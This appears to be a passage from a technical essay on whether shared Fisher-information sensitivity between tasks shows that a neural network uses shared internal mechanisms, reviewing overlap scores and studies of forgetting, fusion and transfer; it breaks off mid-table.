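# Whether shared Fisher sensitivity between tasks implies shared internal mechanisms

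## Fisher information and the scores of overlap between tasks

In statistics, Fisher information measures how much information an observation provides about an unknown parameter of the process that produced it. In a neural network, the parameters are the weights, and the Fisher information of a weight measures how strongly the network's outputs react when that weight changes slightly. The reaction depends on the inputs, so the same network has one pattern of sensitivities when it translates French and another when it adds numbers. Researchers compare these patterns, and when the outputs on two tasks are sensitive to the same weights, they often conclude that the network uses the same internal mechanisms for both.

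An early example comes from *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), in which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues trained one network on several tasks in sequence. They took a large overlap in Fisher information between two tasks to mean that the network was using its weights for both, and so sharing representations between them. Whether that inference is sound depends a good deal on what the overlap compares, and several versions of the measure are in use.

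### Weights, loss and the per-example gradient

A neural network is a function with a long list of adjustable numbers, the weights, written θ. Given an input x, the network assigns a probability p(y|x, θ) to every possible output y. A language model, for instance, assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Here, a task is a distribution of inputs, each paired with an output the network has to predict.

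The loss on one example is −log p(y|x, θ), where y is the correct output. It is near zero when the network gives the correct output a probability near one, and grows as that probability shrinks. Training lowers the average loss through many small changes to the weights.

The per-example gradient g is the list of derivatives of log p(y|x, θ) with respect to each weight. Each entry is the rate at which the log-probability of y changes as that weight increases. The gradient of the loss has the same entries with opposite signs, so the squared entries are identical.

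A model with a single weight w illustrates most of this. Given an input x, it outputs 1 with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)) and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the log-probability of an output y with respect to w is g = (y − p)x. At x = 1 and p = 0.9, g is 0.1 for the output 1 and −0.9 for the output 0, so the less likely output has the larger gradient in magnitude.

### The Fisher matrix and how far the outputs move

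The Fisher matrix is the average outer product of per-example gradients:

F = E[g gᵀ]

The Fisher information matrix averages g gᵀ over inputs x from the task and, for each input, over outputs y sampled from the network's predictions. Here g is the gradient of log p(y|x) with respect to the network's n weights, so g gᵀ is an n-by-n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is gᵢgⱼ. After averaging, each diagonal entry is the mean squared gradient for one weight, and each off-diagonal entry measures how much two weights affect the outputs together.

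In the one-weight model F is a single number. The network outputs 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, so F = 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, which is p(1 − p). At p = 0.5 it would be 0.25, and at p = 0.999 about 0.001, so the Fisher information shrinks as the network becomes more confident. In *TASK2VEC*, Achille, Lam and colleagues (2019) derived the same behaviour for a two-layer network and found that in larger networks the overall size of the Fisher information tracks task difficulty.

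It isn't obvious why an average of squared gradients should measure how far the outputs move. The link runs through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Shift the weights by a small vector d. For one input, the divergence between the old and the new predictions is

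KL = E[log p(y|x, θ) − log p(y|x, θ + d)]

with y drawn from the old predictions. Now expand the second term around θ:

log p(y|x, θ + d) ≈ log p(y|x, θ) + gᵀd + ½ dᵀHd

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-probability. After the subtraction only −E[g]ᵀd − ½ dᵀE[H]d remains.

The linear part vanishes. Since g = ∇p/p, its average over outputs is the sum of ∇p over all y, which is the gradient of the total probability. The total is always one, so its gradient is zero. For the quadratic part, differentiating ∇p/p again gives H = ∇²p/p − g gᵀ. The average of ∇²p/p is zero for the same reason as before, and so −E[H] = E[g gᵀ]. Averaging over the inputs of the task then gives

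KL ≈ ½ dᵀFd

with an error of third order in d, which is how Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, states it. *Natural Gradient Methods* (2023) reaches the same matrix by differentiating the divergence twice. (Achille and colleagues print the formula without the one half, which changes none of the scores below.)

In the one-weight model with p = 0.9 and x = 1, the formula gives a divergence of ½ × 0.09 × 0.01 = 0.00045 for a shift of 0.1 in w, and the exact value is 0.00044. For a shift of 5, the formula gives 1.1, while the exact value is 0.40. The Fisher matrix approximates the divergence well for small changes to the current weights, but it can be badly off for larger ones.

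### True and empirical Fisher

Many implementations take y from the dataset's labels instead of from the network's predictions. The result is called the empirical Fisher, a misleading name because it generally isn't an estimate of the Fisher matrix. If every label in the dataset is 1 in the one-weight model, the empirical Fisher is 0.1² = 0.01, a ninth of the true value. If one label in ten were 0, as the model predicts, the two would be equal.

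*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) gives two conditions for expecting the empirical Fisher to agree with the true Fisher. The model must be able to reproduce the true distribution of outputs, and there must be enough data, relative to the model's capacity, to determine that distribution. Large networks mostly fail the second condition. They can fit their training labels almost perfectly, which drives the gradient for each example, and therefore the empirical Fisher, towards zero even while the curvature of the loss stays well above zero. Using the training labels also saves little computation, because sampling one output per input from the network's predictions takes the same amount and gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher.

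A cruder variant squares the summed gradient of a whole batch of examples. If two examples have gradients of +1 and −1 for some weight, their mean squared gradient is 1, but their sum is 0, so the batched version gives a sensitivity of 0. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, found this version in popular software libraries and compared it with the alternatives. In his harder test, he split a ten-class image dataset into five two-class tasks and trained a network on them in sequence, with a Fisher-based penalty against forgetting. Final accuracy was 84.9 percent with exactly computed sensitivities, 83.3 percent with the empirical Fisher, 83.4 percent with the batched version and 69.5 percent with no penalty. The first three figures have standard errors of about 0.7 points, so the gap between the variants is modest. The variants differed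 far more in scale, and on his easier test the batched version needed a penalty strength orders of magnitude larger than the exact one.

Batching does little harm if the labels are drawn from the network itself. E[g] = 0 for each input, so the products between different examples average to zero, and what remains is proportional to the true diagonal. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Fishers for Free*, and the default setting of AWS's *task2vec*, the published code for Achille and colleagues' method, relies on it. It can still be hard to tell which matrix a paper used. Li and colleagues list Task2Vec among the users of the empirical Fisher, but the Task2Vec paper defines its matrix with labels drawn from the model, and the default code does the same.

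### Why the diagonal

The full Fisher matrix for a network with n weights has n² entries. For a billion weights, that is 10¹⁸ numbers, or four exabytes at four bytes each. The matrix is symmetric, so only about half of it needs to be stored, but that would still fill two million one-terabyte drives for one task. The diagonal has a billion entries and needs four gigabytes, the same as the weights at that precision.

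In practice, researchers mostly compute the diagonal Fisher, which keeps one sensitivity E[gᵢ²] for each weight and discards the terms that relate different weights. Li and colleagues estimate that this takes about as much compute as training on a few hundred or a few thousand examples. They list comparing tasks, pruning networks and merging separately trained models among its uses. All of these uses treat each weight as if it acted alone, an approximation that can fail when weights compensate for one another.

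### Three scores of overlap

Take a network with three weights and two tasks, A and B, with these diagonal sensitivities:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 16 | 9 | 0 |
| Task B | 16 | 0 | 9 |

Both tasks depend most on weight 1, and each has a second weight to itself. How much do they overlap?

**The EWC overlap.** Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a training method that protects an old task while the network learns a new one. It attaches a spring to every weight, pulling it back to its old value with a stiffness proportional to its diagonal Fisher entry. To see whether the network then kept separate weights for separate tasks, they divided each task's Fisher matrix by its trace, the sum of its diagonal, so that both matrices had trace one. They then computed the squared Fréchet distance between the two:

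d² = ½ tr(F̂_A + F̂_B − 2(F̂_A F̂_B)^½)

The overlap is 1 − d². It equals one when the two matrices are proportional and zero when the tasks depend on entirely separate weights. For diagonal matrices with normalized entries âᵢ and b̂ᵢ the traces add up to two, and the score reduces to

overlap = Σᵢ √(âᵢ b̂ᵢ)

In the example, the normalized sensitivities are (0.64, 0.36, 0) and (0.64, 0, 0.36), and the overlap is 0.64.

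The paper's second line for d², ½‖F̂_A^½ − F̂_B^½‖, is missing a square on the norm. Implementing it as printed would give the example an overlap of 0.58, and would give two tasks with no weights in common a score of 0.29 instead of zero. Even with the square restored, the second line agrees with the first only when the matrices commute (F̂_A F̂_B = F̂_B F̂_A). *Matrix versions of the Hellinger distance* (2019) sets out several ways to extend a distance between lists of probabilities to matrices, which give different results when the matrices don't commute. Diagonal matrices always commute, and *On the Bures-Wasserstein distance between positive definite matrices* (Bhatia, Jain and Lim, 2017) notes that for them the Fréchet distance (under another name) reduces to the ordinary Hellinger distance between probability distributions.

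**The Task2Vec cosine.** Achille and colleagues wanted to describe a whole task by a list of numbers, so that one could look up similar tasks. They use the diagonal Fisher as the list, but they don't compare two lists directly, since different weights have sensitivities on very different scales. They first divide each entry by the sum of the two tasks' entries and then take the cosine between the ratios:

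cos( F_A/(F_A + F_B), F_B/(F_A + F_B) )

with the division done entry by entry. (Their distance is one minus this cosine.) In the example the ratios are (0.5, 1, 0) for task A and (0.5, 0, 1) for task B. Their dot product is 0.25, each has squared length 1.25, and the cosine is 0.20.

**Fisher alignment**, from Sweeney's *The Geometry of Updates* (2026), is the cosine between the two full matrices, each treated as a vector of n² entries. For diagonal matrices, it equals the cosine between the two lists of sensitivities, which in the example is 256/337, or 0.76.

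When alignment is computed from the full Fisher matrices rather than their diagonals, the dot product of the two matrices equals E[(g·g′)²], where g is the gradient on a random example from task A and g′ is the gradient on an independent example from task B. This can be estimated without storing the matrices. Alignment is high when gradients from the two tasks tend to lie along the same line in weight space. Because the square removes the sign, two tasks that push the weights in exactly opposite directions count as perfectly aligned. Sweeney uses the empirical Fisher and compresses the information about a language model's output layer into a 16-kilobyte signature for each task.

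One pair of tasks, then, has an overlap of 0.64, 0.20 or 0.76. The scores also respond differently to changes in the example:

| | EWC overlap | Task2Vec cosine | Fisher alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example as given | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Task B's sensitivities ten times larger | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| A hundred more weights, each with sensitivity 0.001 on both tasks | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

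The EWC overlap and Fisher alignment ignore the overall size of a task's sensitivities, and large entries dominate both scores. The Task2Vec cosine counts every weight, however small its entries. A weight that barely affects either task has the ratios 0.5 and 0.5, exactly like weight 1, and enough such weights push the score towards one. If both entries are exactly zero, the ratio is undefined, so AWS's code adds 10⁻⁸ to the denominator. "High Fisher overlap" could therefore mean quite different things, so a report of it needs to name the score.

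### The probe network

All three scores compare entry i of one matrix with entry i of the other, which makes sense only if weight i is the same weight in both. Achille and colleagues note that Fisher matrices from different networks are not directly comparable. Networks with different designs usually have different numbers of weights. Two copies of one design, trained from different random starting points, have the same number, but the five-hundredth weight in one copy has no particular relation to the five-hundredth in the other. Even within one network, reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, shuffles the diagonal Fisher without changing any output.

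Their solution is to run every task through the same network, called a probe network. They used a ResNet-34, a 34-layer image classifier already trained on the large ImageNet collection of photographs. For each new task, they retrain only the final classifying layer, then compute the diagonal Fisher for the weights in the rest of the network. They then average the values within each filter, a small group of weights that together detect one visual pattern. This gives every task a list of the same length, with one number per filter, however many classes the task has.

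When Achille and colleagues used the lists to pick a ready-made feature extractor for a new task, the error depended on the probe. It was about 10 percent higher than with the best available extractor when the probe was a ResNet, and 38 percent higher when it was VGG, an older design.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured Fisher overlap in a network that had learned both tasks. The body of a Task2Vec probe has learned neither, so its Fisher entries describe which existing features a new classifier relies on. A high overlap score from the probe is evidence about the probe itself, and we can infer little from it about how two networks trained for the tasks would work internally.

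### Activations, circuits, patching and superposition

Claims about mechanisms concern what happens inside the network while it runs, so they rest on activations, the numbers that neurons produce on a particular input. Activations change from one input to the next, while the weights stay fixed. The gradient connects the two. In an ordinary layer, as Sweeney recalls, the gradient of a weight is the activation entering it times an error signal that comes back from the output. The diagonal Fisher entry of a weight is therefore the average of (activation × error signal)², which is small if the neuron feeding the weight is inactive on the task or if nothing downstream depends on the result.

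A mechanism is the sequence of internal computations by which a network produces its output on a task. Researchers usually describe one as a circuit, a subset of the network's parts that is causally responsible for some behaviour. In transformers, the design behind current language models, these parts are often attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. One well-known small circuit continues repeated sequences. For example, a text might contain "Anna Kowalska" and later "Anna" again. At the position of "Kowalska", one head records that the previous word was "Anna". When "Anna" appears again, a head in a later layer matches that record to the current word and raises the probability of "Kowalska".

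Researchers test whether a part of a network belongs to a circuit by intervening on it. In activation patching, they run the network on one input, say "The capital of Japan is", and store its activations. They then run it on "The capital of France is", replace one activation with its stored counterpart, and measure how far the prediction moves from Paris towards Tokyo. A large move means that the activation carries information the answer depends on. Patching replaces a whole activation and leaves the weights unchanged, whereas the Fisher matrix describes the effect of tiny changes to the weights.

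Networks can also store more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. For example, two neurons can store three features as directions 120 degrees apart in the plane of their activations: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The features interfere a little, but later layers can separate them as long as they are rarely active together. Each feature gives the first neuron a nonzero activation, either 1 or −0.5. Any weight leading out of that neuron can therefore have a nonzero Fisher entry both on a task that uses only the first feature and on a task that uses only the second.

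## The argument from overlap to shared mechanism

Fisher overlap describes a network's weights, but people usually want to draw conclusions from it about what the network does. The claim that two tasks "share something" can mean at least four things, and Fisher information is much more directly relevant to some of them than to others.

### Four senses of sharing

Consider a language model that can add numbers in figures ("17 + 25") and numbers in words ("seventeen plus twenty-five").

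The weakest claim is that the same weights matter for both tasks, so a small change to one of these weights alters the answers on both. Fisher overlap measures this fairly directly.

"Shared mechanism" could also mean that the same components (attention heads and MLP blocks) are active in both tasks. But a single MLP block in BERT-Base, a 2018 language model with 110 million weights, contains about 4.7 million weights, so two tasks could both need that block and have hardly any important weights in common. Some components also appear in nearly every circuit. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared circuits for grammar with circuits for other uses of language and found that most of the overlap came from a backbone of MLP blocks spread over all the layers. Leaving out the backbone cut each circuit to half its size or less. Neuroscientists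 have a similar problem with brain regions. According to *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), activity in the same large regions is compatible with "both shared and distinct computations".

A third possibility is that the network represents the same information in the same directions. For example, the last digit of the sum might lie along the same direction in the activations whether the prompt writes the numbers in digits or in words. Researchers sometimes infer this from shared components. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) listed the 500 neurons most selective for a concept in each language, found that any two languages shared about a sixth of them, and took this as a sign of a more compact representation. But a direction is a pattern across many neurons, and two different directions can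 share some of their strongest neurons.

Finally, the model might use the same algorithm for both tasks, such as adding digit by digit and carrying the one. It might have a single copy that handles both kinds of prompt, or it might have learned the algorithm twice, in different weights.

Fisher overlap treats these two cases very differently, as a tiny example shows. Take a network with two inputs, a and b. On task A, b is always zero, and on task B, a is always zero. One version of the network adds the inputs and multiplies the result by a single weight, so that the probability of outputting 1 is

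p = 1/(1 + e^(−w(a + b)))

The other version has a separate weight for each input:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w₁a + w₂b)))

Suppose one version of a network uses a single weight w for tasks A and B, while another uses w₁ for A and w₂ for B. If w₁ and w₂ both equal w, the two versions perform the same operation and give the same output on every input. The EWC overlap is 1 in the first version because both tasks depend on w. It is 0 in the second because w₁ has a Fisher entry of zero on task B and w₂ has a Fisher entry of zero on task A. A low overlap therefore can't rule out a common algorithm, and a high overlap is at best evidence that the tasks use a single physical copy of it.

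*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between two kinds of circuit overlap. Structural overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Functional overlap, or cross-task faithfulness, is how well the circuit for one task reproduces the full model's behaviour on the other. Functional overlap can be high even when structural overlap is low.

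### The four premises

Suppose the conclusion is the one-copy claim, that the network runs the same computation in the same weights on both tasks. The argument from Fisher overlap to this conclusion has four premises.

- **P1.** If a weight has a large Fisher entry on a task, the task depends on that weight.
- **P2.** If the Fisher matrices of two tasks overlap strongly, both tasks depend on the same weights.
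- **P3.** Weights that both tasks depend on play the same role in both.
- **P4.** If the same weights play the same role in both tasks, the tasks share a mechanism.

P1 is close to a theorem. If weight i alone changes by a small amount d, the outputs change by a KL divergence of about ½Fᵢᵢd², so a large entry does mean that the outputs react. This holds only for small changes. P1 doesn't claim that weights with small entries are unimportant. That claim would be harder to defend, because Kirkpatrick and colleagues found in a test with random noise that their Fisher estimates were overconfident that such weights were unimportant.

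P2 depends on which score is used and what counts as strong. Unrelated tasks usually have an EWC overlap above zero. Suppose the sensitivities on tasks A and B are independent of each other, and each is the square of a random number from a standard normal distribution. With many weights, the score Σᵢ √(âᵢ b̂ᵢ) then approaches the square of the average absolute value of such a number, which is 2/π, or 0.64. More uneven sensitivities give a lower score, such as e⁻¹, or 0.37, when they are log-normal and their natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 2. In real networks, some layers may be more sensitive than others on almost any task, which would raise the score. An overlap of 0.7 can therefore be judged high or low only by comparison with tasks known to be unrelated.

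At P3, the argument goes beyond what the Fisher matrix contains. A weight multiplies one activation and passes the result to another neuron. Its role in a task consists of the information the activation carries and what the rest of the network does with the result. The Fisher entry depends on how large the activation and the error signal are, but not on what they represent.

P4 leaves open how much the tasks have to share, even though it looks like a matter of definition. A language model uses the same output matrix to turn its last activations into word probabilities whether it is translating or doing arithmetic, so any two tasks trivially share a mechanism. The conclusion is interesting only if the shared weights include a good part of what is specific to the two tasks.

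### Who has reasoned this way

Kirkpatrick and colleagues based their claim about shared representations on an experiment with tasks built from MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. For each new task, they chose one random rearrangement of the pixels and applied it to every image. The labels stayed the same, and each task was as hard as the original.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured the overlap in a network with six hidden layers of 100 neurons each, comparing two amounts of shuffling. In one version they shuffled only an 8 by 8 square of pixels in the middle of the picture, about 8 percent of the total. In the other, they shuffled a 26 by 26 square, or 86 percent. With the small square, the tasks depended on similar weights throughout the network. With the large one, the overlap was much smaller in the early layers, but the layers near the output still served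 both tasks. The researchers attributed this to the inputs now looking very different while the labels stayed the same.

They described a large overlap as showing that EWC "enables sharing of representations", and concluded that networks trained this way "reuse shared components of the network". Their measurement, however, was about weights. P1 and P2 lead from the score to a claim about weights, but the claims about representations and components also need something like P3.

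In this experiment, the inference from overlap to shared mechanism is plausible, at least for the later layers. A new task can still use the weights that EWC's penalty holds in place. If the second task is sensitive to such a weight, it is probably using what the first task learned there. The tasks also make sharing possible, since their images differ only in the order of their pixels. Once the early layers have adjusted for the new order, the later layers can do what they did before.

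However, all of that comes from knowing how the tasks were constructed, not from the overlap score. Inferring a shared mechanism from overlap alone can go wrong in the first layer. After the large shuffle, a weight leading from a particular pixel receives a different part of the digit on each task. The weight could easily be sensitive on both tasks because both shuffles happen to put ink at that pixel, and still play a different role in each.

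Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, applied the same overlap score to pairs of networks. They were studying model fusion, in which one averages the weights of several trained models, and they suspected that the average keeps what the models have in common and loses the rest. To test this, they trained copies of BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and planted a shortcut in part of the training data for each copy. The shortcuts used artificial marker words:

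- With the single-token shortcut, one marker meant a negative review and another a positive one.
- The token-in-context shortcut worked the same way, but only when a third marker was also present.
- With the ordered-pair shortcut, the label depended on which of two markers came first.

When they averaged a token-in-context model with an ordered-pair model, the result could still classify reviews, but neither shortcut worked any more.

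Their explanation was that common knowledge is stored in the same weights and separate knowledge in different ones. They computed the diagonal empirical Fisher on 200 reviews, using the reviews unchanged for the common knowledge. For the shortcuts, they added the markers and reversed the original labels, so that only the shortcut gave the right answer.

| Pair of models | Overlap on plain reviews | Overlap on shortcuts |
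|---|---|---|
| Token in context and ordered pair | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Token in context and single token | 0.77 | 0.68 |

Zaman and colleagues concluded that shared knowledge is "typically governed by similar weights", and unshared knowledge by distinct weights. Comparing individual weights across two networks is less of a problem here than usual because both started from the same pretrained BERT and were trained for at most three passes through the new data. Weight i in one therefore probably still corresponds to weight i in the other.

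The numbers are harder to interpret. An overlap of 0.68 is far from zero, which would mean distinct weights, but close to the 0.64 that independent sensitivities can produce. The gaps of 0.12 and 0.09 come from two pairs of models and have no error bars. The inputs are also a confound. Both networks received the same 200 texts for the plain reviews, but for the shortcuts each received texts with its own markers. Fisher entries depend on the activations, so identical inputs alone would tend to raise the overlap.

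This result also does not by itself show that the models share mechanisms. Zaman and colleagues count knowledge as shared when both models do well on the same dataset, and they note that models can reach similar losses in different ways. Their second pair of models may be an example. The single-token model also gets the token-in-context examples right, because its rule covers them, but accuracy on these examples drops when the two models are averaged. Zaman and colleagues take this drop as a sign that the models rely on different skills.

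In *Learning Non-linguistic Skills without Sacrificing Linguistic Proficiency*, Sharma, Muralidhar and Ramakrishnan (2023) used Fisher information to explain forgetting. They trained BERT further on about 41,000 arithmetic problems, and it then did worse on eight of the nine language tasks in GLUE, a standard collection. Its score for judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) fell from 0.59 to 0.08, where zero is chance. Its accuracy fell from 86.8 to 70.3 percent at judging whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), and from 65.3 to 47.3 percent at judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE).

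They then trained separate copies of BERT on arithmetic and on each of these three language tasks. In each attention layer, they picked the 800 weights, out of more than two million, with the largest Fisher entries for arithmetic, and checked the same weights' Fisher entries for the language tasks. The language tasks were also sensitive to these weights, to varying degrees, and Sharma and colleagues attributed the forgetting to "parameter-sharing".

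This is a smaller claim than the one in the EWC paper, since it needs only P1 and P2. The evidence is still thin, consisting of plots with no correlation coefficient and no random set of 800 weights for comparison. The three tasks are supposed to be the ones that suffered most, but MNLI and QNLI, two other GLUE tasks, lost 51 and 40 points of accuracy, far more than MRPC or RTE. The paper adds that WNLI, the one task with no loss, is the least sensitive to the 800 weights, although none of the four models was trained on it. The WNLI score was 56.33 percent both before and after, about the same as always giving the more common answer, so there was probably little to forget.

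Sharma and colleagues' remedy provides better evidence. They trained BERT on the same arithmetic problems, but added an EWC penalty, with Fisher entries computed from ordinary text, and a loss term for the size of numbers. The scores on the language tasks returned to roughly their earlier levels, with 0.58 on CoLA and 86.9 percent on MRPC. If holding the sensitive weights in place preserves a skill, then the skill depends on those weights, as P1 claims.

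*Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026) also moves from weights to mechanisms, and does so within a single sentence. It used a gradient-based method (not the Fisher matrix) to find the weights most involved when a language model replaces one German article with another, such as "der" with "die". The most affected weights overlapped substantially between grammatical contexts for the same pair of articles, and much less in a control group of different articles. This control provides a baseline, which neither *Fuse to Forget* nor the arithmetic study has. However, the paper concludes that the model relies on "a shared subset of parameters rather than disjoint, transition-specific mechanisms". The evidence is about parameters, and the conclusion mentions mechanisms only in the alternative it rules out.

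Sometimes the argument is reversed, with shared features as the assumption and Fisher overlap as the conclusion. *Analysis and Prediction of NLP Models Via Task Embeddings* (2021), for example, justifies describing tasks by their Fisher information on the grounds that "similar tasks should use similar features".

### What overlap predicts

The best argument for Fisher overlap is that it is useful in practice. People have used it to group tasks, choose what to train on and explain what a network forgets, and it often does better than the obvious alternatives.

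Achille and colleagues computed Task2Vec lists for 1,460 image tasks. Some tasks involved telling apart the species within one biological order, such as rodents, and others involved classifying clothes, for instance by whether a garment was made of denim. For the species tasks, they compared the distance between two lists with the distance between the two orders in the biological family tree. The distances didn't match perfectly, but tasks with similar lists tended to involve closely related orders. Bird tasks from two separate photo collections also had similar lists.

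Similarity between Fisher lists reflects more than similarity between pictures. Many of the clothing tasks used the same pictures and differed only in the question. When Achille and colleagues described these tasks by their average activations, the tasks all fell into one uninformative cluster. The Fisher lists separated them sensibly, with "jeans", "denim" and "ripped" close together.

The candidate feature extractors in their selection test were networks they had trained on other tasks. The table shows how many more errors each selection method led to than the best available extractor.

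| Way of choosing | Species tasks | Mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +60% | +112% |
| Always the general ImageNet extractor | +30% | +76% |
| Smallest Task2Vec distance | +43% | +40% |
| Task2Vec distance, adjusted for complexity | +10% | +29% |

On the species tasks, choosing an extractor by similarity alone did worse than always using the general extractor. An extractor trained on a closely related task may have learned too little because the task was too simple. The adjusted version of the method subtracts 0.15 times the distance between the extractor's original task and a task with nothing to learn, which favours extractors from harder tasks. With that correction, the method comfortably beat the general extractor.

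For language, Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*, trained BERT on one task and then on a second, for more than 3,000 combinations of 33 tasks and different amounts of data. The first task often helped a great deal. When the second task had only 1,000 examples, the best first task of the same general type raised performance by 47 percent on average. To predict which first task would help, they computed the diagonal empirical Fisher for each task and ranked the candidates by cosine similarity to the second task. The top candidate usually helped and was often the best one. They describe the Fisher matrix as showing which parameters are "most useful for the task", which restates P1.

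Li and colleagues repeated the test on 22 of these datasets. Fisher similarity again ranked the candidates better than the rule of choosing the largest dataset. A substitute that needs less computation, the running average of squared gradients that the training software already keeps, did slightly better than Fisher similarity. So good predictions don't seem to require a very accurate Fisher matrix.

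Sweeney gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B the same prompts in every task and changed only which words counted as correct answers. The activations were therefore identical across tasks, and choosing training data by their similarity picked the best source 20 percent of the time, which is chance. Choosing by Fisher alignment in the output layer picked it 66.7 percent of the time. The two methods did about equally well on more natural differences between 100 subject areas. The result with identical activations shows that Fisher alignment carries information about transfer that activation similarity doesn't. It also separates two of the senses of sharing, because tasks with identical representations can still need quite different changes to the output layer's weights.

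The newest evidence concerns forgetting. *MIXSD* (2026) is mainly about a way to teach language models new facts without damaging their other abilities. The method trains the model on text that it has partly written itself, so that the training targets are less foreign to it. To find out why this helps, the researchers estimated the diagonal empirical Fisher of three Qwen3 models on 979 questions about mathematics, programming and general knowledge. They then measured how strongly each training run had moved the sensitive weights:

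R = (average Fisher entry along the update) / (average Fisher entry over all weights)

The average in the numerator counts each entry in proportion to the square of how far its weight moved. If the sensitivities are 16, 9 and 0, as for task A in the previous section's example, their plain average is 8.3. An update that moves only the first weight has an R of 16/8.3, or 1.9, and one that moves only the third has an R of zero. R doesn't depend on the overall size of the update, which cancels out.

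Across 40 to 45 saved versions of each model, R correlated with the loss of accuracy on the old questions, while the size of the update hardly did.

| Model | Correlation of forgetting with R | Correlation of forgetting with update size |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion weights | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 4 billion weights | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| 8 billion weights | 0.57 | 0.10 |

The difference is clear, although a correlation of 0.56 accounts for only about a third of the variation. There are also exceptions. When the largest model learned a set of arithmetic operations, ordinary training had an R of 1.25 and lowered accuracy by 18.7 points, while one version of the new method had a higher R, 1.39, but lowered accuracy by only 5.6 points.

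It is tempting to see this as a direct confirmation of the formula KL ≈ ½dᵀFd, but the formula makes a different prediction. According to it, the damage should grow with R multiplied by the squared size of the update. Here are three ways of teaching the middle model the same small set of facts:

| Training method | Squared size of update | R | Product | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 28 | 0.99 | 28 | 39 points |
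| Mixed targets (30 percent from the model's unaided output) | 64 | 0.70 | 44 | 8 points |
| Learning from the model's own attempts | 347 | 0.81 | 281 | 22 points |

Ordinary fine-tuning has the smallest product but did the most damage. Its updates may be too large for an approximation that holds only near the original weights, or the Fisher diagonal may leave out too much. Accuracy is also an indirect measure of how far the outputs moved. After ordinary fine-tuning on these facts, the smallest model answered about 60 percent of the questions on one general-knowledge test with a short stock phrase and almost no reasoning. This lowers its score, but the model may still have the knowledge needed to answer. The correlation with R is therefore good evidence that the direction of an update matters for forgetting, but weaker evidence for the theory that led people to look for the correlation.

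### Why prediction needs only P1 and P2

Suppose the network takes one training step on a random example from task B. The weights change by ηg′, where g′ is the gradient on that example and η is the size of the step. For a small step, the outputs on task A move by

KL ≈ ½η² g′ᵀF_A g′

Averaged over examples from task B, g′g′ᵀ becomes that task's empirical Fisher, F_B, so the expected movement on task A is

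½η² tr(F_A F_B)

The trace is the dot product used to compute Fisher alignment. In the three-weight example it is 16 × 16 = 256, since only the first weight affects both tasks. A step of η = 0.01 changes the outputs on task A by about 0.013. If task B depended only on the third weight, the trace would be zero and task A would be unaffected to this order of approximation.

This calculation doesn't depend on what a weight does. It relies on P1 for task A's sensitivity to certain weights, and on P2 for the claim that training on task B moves those same weights. The first weight could detect edges on one task and count commas on the other, and the interference would be just as large. Superposition can produce this situation, because unrelated features then share neurons.

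The calculation also gives the size of the effect on task A, but not whether it is good or bad. To first order, the change in the log-probability of a correct answer on task A is η times the dot product of its gradient with g′, which can be positive or negative. The Fisher matrix doesn't contain this sign, which is why Sharma and colleagues could use common sensitivities to explain why one skill destroyed another, while Vu and colleagues used them to find tasks that would help each other. Both uses are reasonable, because overlap indicates how strongly two tasks are coupled through the weights, and whether the coupling helps or hurts depends on other things, including how training proceeds.

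Successful predictions might still count as indirect evidence for P3, but the support would come from the transfer itself, which can be measured without computing a Fisher matrix. If weights generally had unrelated roles on two tasks, we would expect training on the first to disturb the second about as often as it helped. Vu and colleagues found large and common gains, so the tasks probably did have something useful in common. The transfer doesn't show what that was. In their experiments, training BERT to label parts of speech greatly improved its answers on DROP, a set of reading questions that often require arithmetic, when examples for DROP were scarce. Vu and colleagues found this hard to explain, and it would be rash to conclude that the model uses the same mechanism to answer arithmetic questions and recognize nouns.

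## Equal sensitivity with different computations

Premise P3 holds that weights both tasks depend on play the same role in both. The fairest test of P3 uses the full Fisher matrix, computed exactly, with outputs drawn from the model's own predictions. If two tasks have identical matrices and the network still computes different things for them, the diagonal approximation, the sampling and the choice of score can't explain the difference.

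### Signed and absolute differences

An example is a network with three weights, v, w₁ and w₂, that receives two temperatures, x₁ and x₂, and a flag for the task. On both tasks it first computes w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It then outputs v(w·x) on task A and v|w·x| on task B. With w = (1, −1) and v = 2, the output on task A is twice the first temperature minus the second, 2(x₁ − x₂), and the output on task B is twice the absolute difference between them, 2|x₁ − x₂|.

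Training such a network with squared loss amounts to assuming that the answer y follows a normal distribution around the output f with a fixed spread, here 1. The gradient of the log-probability is then g = (y − f)∇f, where ∇f is the gradient of the output itself. If y comes from the model, (y − f)² averages to 1, and so

F = E[∇f ∇fᵀ]

On task A, ∇f is (w·x, vx₁, vx₂). On task B it is the same list multiplied by the sign of w·x. Two inputs are enough to see the effect:

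| Input | Output on A | ∇f on A | Output on B | ∇f on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4 | (2, 6, 2) | 4 | (2, 6, 2) |
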